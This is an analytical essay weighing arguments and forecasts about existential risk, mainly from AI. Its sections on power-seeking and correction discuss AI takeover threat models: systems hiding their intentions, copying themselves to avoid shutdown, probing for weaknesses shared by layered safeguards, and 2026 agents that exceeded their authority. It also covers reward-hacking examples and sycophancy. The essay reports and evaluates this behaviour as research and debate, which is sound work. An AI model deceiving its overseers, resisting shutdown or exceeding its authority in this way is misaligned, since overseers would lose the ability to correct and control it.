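Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

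Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable, but its mistakes can be serious. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom identified the problem with relying on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, and their proposed correction was also disputed.

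Very small probability estimates deserve suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. The physics, if correct, may imply a probability that low, but nobody can be that sure they have made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues argue that some speculative risks can be dismissed even though no argument is certain to be sound. Their example is the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The same reply works for the simulation, where any action might please or annoy the operators. It doesn't work for a collider, because people have proposed ways that turning it on could cause a disaster, and leaving it off avoids them.

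The result also depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is usually the number people know least about. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this chance may be small. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little basis for choosing a value, but think it overconfident to choose a very low one without a good argument. It is reasonable to demand such an argument from people who want to run an optional experiment that might destroy the planet, but the demand is not evidence that the experiment is dangerous.

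Scientists can also reduce the risk of error by finding a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's evidence from dead stars is such a second argument, because it still holds if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong. Two arguments are rarely fully independent, though, because they often come from the same people or rest on the same assumptions.

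The correction also applies in the other direction, so someone who calculates that a disaster is almost certain should lower the estimate to allow for mistakes. Ord and colleagues note that it makes little difference to probabilities in between, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the complaint that concern about AI relies on tiny probabilities, because the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. For the same reason, advocates cannot use the argument from possible error to support a figure like Ord's 10% for AI, and need direct evidence for it.

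## Whether AI could cause extinction

Unaligned AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk. Humanity has no history of living with machines far more capable than people, and nobody has built one to test. Advocates therefore rely on an argument about how such machines would behave, which has five premises:

1. Capability: people will build AI systems that plan, do science and persuade much better than humans.
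2. Goals: some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Power: those systems will try to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. Correction: people will not notice in time, or will fail to fix the systems or switch them off.
5. Means: the systems will be able to kill everyone, and will do it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its conclusion is that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, not that it will kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, so a critic who shows only that AI lacks the means to kill everyone has not answered Carlsmith.

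In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreements about AI among guests on a popular podcast. They used several language models to break down the guests' arguments into chains of premises, then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and value judgements. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships.

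Among the guests of one podcast, most of the disagreement about existential risk came from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They also agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. These guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the language models used in the analysis often had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. But if the finding holds more widely, evidence could settle much of this dispute, though not much of the dispute over humanity's potential.

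### Whether AI will become capable enough

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

AI that can improve itself may not cause an intelligence explosion, because better systems do research faster but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build. If each later generation takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into five years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, ten generations would take about 16 years.

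Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that the slower pattern is more likely. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks, so speeding up one part of it soon leaves progress limited by another. Chips and electricity are limited, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance.

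These are good reasons to doubt runaway growth, but they are weaker against the argument that AI could cause extinction, which doesn't depend on such growth. A system moderately better than the best human scientists might be dangerous enough if a company could run a million copies. Chip makers also overcame the growing difficulty of their research by hiring more people, and AI developers could get the same effect by copying software. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, since a million copied researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

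El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed that none of the conditions for an intelligence explosion had appeared in the 60 years since I. J. Good proposed the idea. He wrote that humans had conceived every major advance in AI system design between 2023 and 2025. He also reported that when researchers tried to make systems improve themselves, the gains levelled off after one or two rounds.

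His graphs are less persuasive. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard formula for its effect, so it could not have shown a system making better use of the same computers. Another shows annual gains on a multiple-choice test falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

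Part of El Louadi's paper, dated 30 November 2025, is already out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

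Anthropic and OpenAI still rely heavily on people. Humans supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully needed human intervention. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The lack of a doubling is what one would expect from a bottleneck. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to halve the time research takes. This calculation treats Anthropic's percentage as a share of working time, which it may not be, and leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%.

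El Louadi is therefore still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but there are now signs of AI taking over the work of improving AI. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame covered in September 2026, tentatively extrapolated that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This assumes that recent trends continue, which Thorstad's bottlenecks might prevent.

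Another sceptical claim has held up less well. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) stated that language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. It was roughly three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for a model that METR tested the following March.

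Brookings also reported that many researchers doubt that general intelligence will come from systems trained to predict the next word. This doubt has held up better, because METR's tasks cover only part of what people can do. But even Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually.

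### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Developers cannot write down everything people value and program it into a machine, so they train a system by rewarding some behaviour. The system may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, a system rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

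The philosophical version of the extinction worry is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) explains that the machine would need no malice to wipe people out, because they would be in the way.

Thorstad accepts that training produces some wrong goals but denies that they would be wrong enough to threaten humanity. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be a threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. The experiments in which systems learned the wrong goals mostly used very simple systems, which had no understanding of what their designers were trying to achieve.

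Language models have some idea of what people want. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used this scenario to illustrate the danger of a badly chosen goal. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

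This weakens the old idea of a machine that destroys the world by taking an order too literally. It is much less informative about what a system would do once it had power. A system can know what people regard as wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it. A deceptive system would therefore have given him the same answer as a trustworthy one.

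El Louadi argues that language models are too deferential to be dangerous, citing their tendency to flatter users. But flattery is also a small example of training producing behavior that developers didn't intend. Developers wanted accurate answers but rewarded the ones people liked, so the models learned to please.

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company exceeded their authority, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' systems. Advocates see this as early evidence that developers are losing control. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the Los Angeles Times quotes in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. Both views can be right, since the argument for extinction also depends on people making mistakes. A later RAND paper takes a position between them, treating unpredictable behaviour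 by AI as a permanent new risk for businesses and governments. Such behaviour shows that systems can act against their developers' wishes, but it is far from evidence that they would sacrifice humanity to achieve their goals.

### Whether it would seek power

Bostrom's argument that many AI systems would seek power is called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will pursue such things.

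Thorstad thinks this inference has two gaps. First, an agent may not pursue power even when it would help with a goal, because agents usually care about several things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Second, an agent may pursue some power without pursuing enough to ruin humanity, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

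The argument for catastrophe therefore requires what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's observation that power is useful is too weak to establish this.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known attempt, published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is a mathematical model of an agent choosing between actions that leave different futures open. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves nine others available. If someone assigned values to the ten outcomes at random, the switched-off outcome would be best only one time in ten, or one time in a thousand if there were 999 others. So for most possible goals, the agent does better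 by staying on.

Thorstad argues that this result cannot support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Developers do not choose a system's goals at random, and they can reward it for accepting shutdown. Keeping one's own options open is also much less drastic than taking away everyone else's. The theorem does give developers a reason not to assume that a system will accept being switched off unless training has specifically encouraged it.

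Advocates have a good reply to part of Thorstad's case. Thorstad attacks a claim about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If one extremely capable system could take over, it would not matter that a hundred others would not try. Thorstad's bank example supports this reply, because banks need vaults even though most people do not rob them.

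But an advocate who weakens the claim to "some" AI systems can no longer appeal to the general tendency that made the danger seem likely. The advocate must then explain why a particular system would have such extreme goals, and why the other hundred, or the people using them, could not stop it.

### Whether people could correct it

An obvious objection is that people could unplug a dangerous machine. Advocates reply that a capable system would expect this and might hide its intentions, copy itself elsewhere or make itself too useful to switch off. People would then have to notice the danger while they could still shut the system down.

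Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to have time to respond to AI's risks. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and power companies have to satisfy regulators and rebuild their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. However capable a system is, its operators can restrict its access, monitor it and require human approval for important actions.

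Slow adoption gives an AI company less time than it gives hospitals, because the company can use a new model for its own research before any hospital has heard of it. The growth in Anthropic's figure between February and August shows how quickly that use can spread. Customers' caution offers little protection against a dangerous system that a company is still developing. It would still help if the company restricted the system's access.

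In the later *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several researchers who expect much faster progress agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about when, or whether, such systems will arrive, which fits what Koçak and colleagues found on the podcast.

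LeCun argues that competition addresses the problem of correction. As Koçak and colleagues summarise it, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them, which will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects new techniques to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would require the most complex software ever written to run without error for a century or more, with no second chance.

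Yampolskiy and LeCun both overstate their case. Yampolskiy's comparison shows that nobody can guarantee safety, but engineers rarely can, and they usually design systems so that one error does not cause a disaster. The spam filter in LeCun's comparison works because a message that gets through does little harm and people can improve the filter afterwards, whereas defences against a superintelligence might have to work the first time.

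Several imperfect safeguards could provide good protection if their failures were unrelated. Three that each missed 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1%. But an AI system trying to get past them would look for a weakness they shared, and the combined miss rate could then be close to 10%.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post that Marcus reproduces that the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. The admission goes against his employer's interest, so it deserves some weight. But it does not show that a plan is impossible, or that anyone will build a superintelligence before a plan exists.

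### Whether it could kill everyone

Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus replied on 10 September that he doesn't think machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would have to explain how motive and superintelligence together would kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

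Marcus thinks the best attempt so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He still finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. He complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. According to CityNews, Coxon himself has said that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

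Marcus takes the dangers of AI seriously. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that someone might use AI to cause chaos, that a government might blame Russia, and that the crisis could escalate into nuclear war. Asked about extinction, he said he didn't know. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths. Marcus's 2026 essay is a strong reply to predictions of extinction by 2030, but it does not settle what might happen several decades later.

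He also questions whether AI researchers have the expertise to make such predictions, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly criticizes journalists who assume that the people building the technology must know best. Knowing how to train a model helps someone judge how capable the next one will be, but helps much less in judging whether a disease would reach an Antarctic research station.

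Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports both sides' views on how AI could cause extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of AI, could easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought such a project would more likely fail, since biological work goes wrong if a single step is wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

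When asked how AI could kill everyone, advocates often compare humanity to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. The amateur can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the grandmaster will use. This is a reasonable defence of not having a detailed scenario, but in chess everyone knows that checkmate is possible. The comparison assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could kill everyone, which is what critics dispute.

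Khlaaf's demand resembles the standard in Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. The article draws that standard from the physicists who took seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the air, and tested it by calculation. It recommends examining separately what AI has shown it can do, how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, because the severity of extinction is almost no guide to its probability. The standard is harder to apply to a superintelligence, because nobody has equations for its behaviour like those the physicists had for heated air.

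RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most systematic attempt to test whether AI could have the means to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought that people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

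The table gives their findings for three scenarios, drawn from Vermeer's own account and the conclusions quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Scenario | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too many people live far from any explosion, and some would survive the winter |
| Pathogens | Likelihood unknown, but extinction not ruled out | Isolated communities would cut themselves off |
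| Geoengineering, here meaning deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to manufacture chemicals on a huge scale without being caught |

The geoengineering result potentially refuted the team's own hypothesis. Geoengineering is also the scenario that depends least on AI, since the researchers judged the threat real even without AI. The nuclear result may change, because RAND relied partly on current safeguards, which governments could weaken by giving AI a role in launch decisions.

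According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing it
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets them all, perhaps without meaning to. The Los Angeles Times column suggests that the RAND team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out, whereas Vermeer's article says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. In 2026 he called predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend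 on untestable assumptions, but someone can doubt a forecast and still accept that the outcome is possible.

The study could understate or overstate the risk. It covers only three known hazards, and a superintelligence might find others or, as RAND acknowledges, combine several. But the researchers also assumed that the AI wanted to exterminate humanity, which few of the advocates' arguments predict. In the paper clip story, people die as a side effect. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to hunt down the last isolated villages unless they got in its way, although it might eventually take the land or materials they depended on.

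RAND's fourth requirement is the hardest to meet quickly, because an AI that killed the people who run power stations and repair data centres would almost certainly lose its own electricity. A comment under Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the AI could take as long as it needed, since people would probably never regain control once they had lost it. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons and use them against everyone. The comment cites the many genocides in history as proof that killing a population is easy for whoever controls it.

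This argument is a strong answer to RAND's practical obstacles, most of which are hard to overcome only in a fast or secret attack. But it assumes that an AI has lasting control, so it depends entirely on the premises about power and correction. That control would itself be an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone died.

People could also lose control without any attack. One researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks extinction could come suddenly, through a rogue system, or slowly, through "gradual disempowerment". In the slow version, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to machines because it is cheaper or more effective, until people can no longer take them back. This does not require a system that schemes to seize power, so Thorstad's objections to power-seeking do not apply.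 However, it gives people much longer to notice and change course. Whether they died out would also depend on what the machines did with the resources people need to live.

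## How the probabilities are estimated and how far to trust them

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from how often it occurs. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* makes the same point about all the most severe catastrophes. Every estimate in this debate therefore comes from an indirect method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers, and every method scored low on at least one.

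### Where the numbers come from

For asteroids and volcanoes, researchers count past events and work out the average interval between them. If the worst kind of event has never happened, they can count smaller ones and extrapolate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for biological attacks by assuming a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor.

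The result depends heavily on that factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten attacks per century each kill at least 100 people. If attacks become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one that kills at least a billion is about 1 in 7,800 per century. If they become only three times rarer, the chance is about 1 in 220.

Even researchers who agree on a formula can get very different answers. Two groups estimated the chance that laboratory work on more dangerous forms of influenza would start a pandemic. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million, according to Beard and colleagues.

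Large scientific models, such as climate models, did much better in the review. Their main drawback is that few people have the skill to adapt them. Their builders also rarely design them to simulate catastrophes, so an extreme result may be a real warning or a sign that the model has failed.

Another approach is to divide a disaster into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith did this for AI. According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, he gave these probabilities for the period to 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

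- 65% that people will be able to build AI systems with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness
- 80% that there will be strong incentives to build and use them
- 40% that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive
- 65% that some of them will seek power in ways that do enormous damage

The product of these four probabilities is about 14%, and his remaining steps reduce the total to 5%. Raising each of the four by 10 percentage points would change the 14% to 25%, and lowering each by 10 would change it to 6%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce a fourfold difference in the result.

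Some philosophers have tried to estimate the risk with almost no evidence about particular hazards. The "doomsday argument" treats the present as a random moment in human history. This implies a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it, in which case the time left is less than 1/39 of the time already past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means a 2.5% chance of ending within about 5,100 years. Another version puts the chance of extinction within a century at 20%. Beard and colleagues rate this whole approach very low for rigour, but think it can provide a starting point to adjust in light of evidence.

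The most common method in Beard and colleagues' review was personal judgement. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Experts' opinions can be useful, and a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. But few people who published estimates reported any such training, or even stated how uncertain they were. Beard and colleagues blame concern for reputation, because an expert who admits to uncertainty may seem less credible. They also found that researchers on existential risk often repeated poor estimates when better ones existed.

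### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to improve on individual judgement with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 80 were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general.

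The participants worked through four stages, discussing their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The institute offered prizes for good explanations. It could not reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, so for distant dates it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the experts' figure for nuclear extinction from a reader's comment below it, and their figure for engineered pathogens from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

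| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts put the total chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of one caused by AI at 12%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. This fits the evidence that a nuclear war could kill billions of people without killing everyone.

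The superforecasters' estimates support the critics on the size of the risk. Their 1% is far below Ord's 1 in 6, although his estimate covers a slightly longer period and also includes collapse and dystopia. For engineered pandemics, his figure is more than 300 times theirs. The experts' figure for that hazard is less reliable than the others because only seven biorisk experts completed the survey at the end of the tournament.

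However, the superforecasters did not conclude that the risk was too small to matter. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars for reducing existential risk.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%. This would be a reason to favour lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

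### Why the two sides did not converge

The tournament was meant to bring opinions closer together, but few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The format may explain some of this. Participants who commented on the results complained of hasty notes, largely anonymous teammates and long waits for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them.

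*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested these explanations in 2023 by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community or by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

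The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger, so the sceptics had not persuaded those three. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

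Both groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would show that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points. A few more years of evidence may therefore reduce the disagreement only slightly.

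Despite their different headline numbers, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar answers to some questions. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as halving the population or making people miserable. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

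Their disagreement also reflected a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. In the tournament, too, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. Some of them may have noticed weaknesses in society that make every hazard worse. But the pattern also suggests that a person's estimate for one hazard partly reflects their general outlook, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement of that hazard.

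The participants' failure to agree doesn't mean they were unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents said their beliefs had changed, and another 41% said it was complicated.

### Whether short-term skill carries over

If people who make good short-term forecasts also judged distant risks well, one could use their track records to decide whom to believe about extinction. The tournament allows a partial test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the predictions with those answers.

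Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

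The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts' estimate either.

Superforecasters' mistakes about AI could still justify raising their estimate of the danger. In a survey after the tournament, those who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. So even if superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, judging by these answers, their estimate would rise only to about 1%, well below the experts'.

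The Forecasting Research Institute expects answers to the next group of questions in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about extinction, because in the 2023 study, people who agreed that very capable AI is likely this century still differed by a factor of more than 100 in their estimates of the chance that it will be catastrophic.

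Track records also reveal little about small risks. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain kind of event at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. If the true chance is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that the event will not happen in 300 independent trials. It would therefore take hundreds of trials to show which forecaster was right, and humanity gets only one trial of extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers and the people who answer them

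Headlines about what AI experts believe usually come from surveys of researchers, who answer without the tournament's teams or prizes. Beard and colleagues criticise most such surveys for poor statistics and a narrow choice of participants, but exempt the work of Katja Grace and colleagues. Grace's 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals.

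The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Researchers also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

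The format of the answer may affect estimates even more than the wording does. According to a reader's comment on the tournament, when the institute had members of the public estimate extinction risk as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when they used percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the difference had surprised the staff. He thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected because they had more settled views or more practice with probability. He is probably right, but even a small fraction of that effect could account for much of the difference between 0.01% and 1%.

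The results of surveys and tournaments depend on who takes part. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and between 38% and 51% of those, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If nobody who ignored the survey shared that view, the share among all the researchers contacted would be between 6% and 8%. There is no good reason to believe this extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who did not reply.

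In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already think that extinction is likely are more willing to make a career of studying it or to take part in forecasting it. Critics are therefore right that experts on existential risk are not a neutral sample of knowledgeable people.

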